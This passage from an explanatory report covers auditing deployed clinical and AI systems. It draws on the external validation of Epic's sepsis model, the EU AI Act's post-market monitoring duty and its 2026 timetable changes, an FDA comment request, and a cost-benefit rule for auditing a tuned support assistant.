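Researchers usually measure such models by the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and found an average of 0.65. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a warning after that is of little use.

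Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, which is still low but better than the old version's 7% to 14%. Yet in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

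Testing a model already in use also produces weaker evidence. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, but an alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so the alert may help create the record that seems to confirm it. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem. Ideally, they would have tested both versions with the alerts hidden, but the hospitals already depended on them.

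A hospital could have run the first version silently for a few months before switching on its alerts, which would have given it a cleaner test for little more than the cost of analysing its own records. The case is weaker evidence on whether a validated metric stays valid under optimisation, because nobody was training the model or paying staff to raise its accuracy score. The 2026 study also did not measure whether either version saved lives.

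### Legal duties to monitor AI systems

The European Union's AI Act makes some monitoring after launch compulsory. *Article 72*, as amended and published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. The company must be able to evaluate whether its system still meets the Act's requirements, and it must include its monitoring plan in the technical documentation.

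In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act applies generally, as originally planned |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements begin for listed uses, such as biometric identification |
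| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements begin for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The amendment didn't postpone Article 72 itself, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as in force since August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. This is a reasonable reading of the law's wording, but the duty has little content yet because a company can't evaluate compliance with requirements that don't apply until 2027 or 2028.

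The amendment also requires the Commission to issue only guidance, whereas it was originally supposed to adopt a legally binding template by 2 February 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* shows the old and new wording together.

Apart from systems for public authorities, those already in use before the high-risk requirements begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Coverage could therefore depend on whether continual tuning counts as a significant change. Even when Article 72 applies, it doesn't require an outcome audit. The provider can monitor its own system, and doesn't have to collect a baseline wave or use a measure that nobody is rewarded for improving.

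The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far imposed no similar general duty, but on 30 September 2025 it requested comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). It was particularly interested in ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs, though monitoring these wouldn't show whether patients were better off. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* is for discussion only and isn't even draft guidance, so it places no new duty on manufacturers.

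### A rule for deciding

An organisation can decide whether an audit is worth its cost by comparing two amounts. The audit pays if:

chance of a serious gap × yearly loss from the gap × share of the loss averted > yearly cost of the audit

Suppose the support company interviews 1,320 customers twice a year, for about $31,700. If a gap opens at a random time, the next wave of interviews is three months away on average, and the result takes about another month. The company can then still avert the remaining eight months of a year's loss. If it has an 80% chance of detecting the gap and acts promptly, it averts roughly half of the year's loss on average.

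The chance of a gap is harder to estimate. In Netflix's review of its own tests, the short measurement was misleading for 5% of all launch decisions and about 20% of the launches it supported. The table uses these figures as a rough range, though a support company's risk could easily be different.

| Case | Chance of a gap | Yearly loss | Share averted | Expected saving | Worth $31,700? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
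| Million requests, higher risk | 20% | $800,000 | 50% | $80,000 | Yes |
| Million requests, lower risk | 5% | $800,000 | 50% | $20,000 | No |
| Million requests, but managers rarely act | 20% | $800,000 | 10% | $16,000 | No |
| 100,000 requests, higher risk | 20% | $80,000 | 50% | $8,000 | No |

For the larger company, the audit breaks even when the chance of a gap is about 8%. With an AI judge good enough to cut each wave to 845 interviews, the break-even chance falls to about 5%, not counting the cost of the judge. Running four waves a year instead of two would raise the share averted by only about 10 percentage points. At the higher risk, the two extra waves would save another $16,000 but cost another $31,700.

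The smaller company would need a 79% chance of a gap to justify the full audit. It could interview 100 people per wave for $1,200, but would then reliably detect only changes of about 18 points or more. Reading a few dozen conversations might be a better use of its money.

The rule leaves out some benefits of auditing. Staff may distort the metric less if they know someone will check it, and a company that finds no gap can optimise the metric further with more confidence. The rule also leaves out the harm from false alarms, which could lead the company to drop a good assistant.

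Whether an audit is worth its cost depends largely on whose losses are counted. A customer who gives up on a broken printer may cost the company nothing, and a hospital's software supplier doesn't bear most of the harm from a missed case of sepsis. An audit can therefore be worthwhile for the public when it isn't for the company, which is the best argument for making some audits compulsory.

A company that isn't sure of its risk can keep the old version, record the identifiers and ask for consent, because these cost almost nothing. The baseline wave is a harder choice because it costs $15,800, and the company has to decide before the tuning starts. If it pays for that wave and the next few show no widening, it can lower its estimate of the risk and audit less often.
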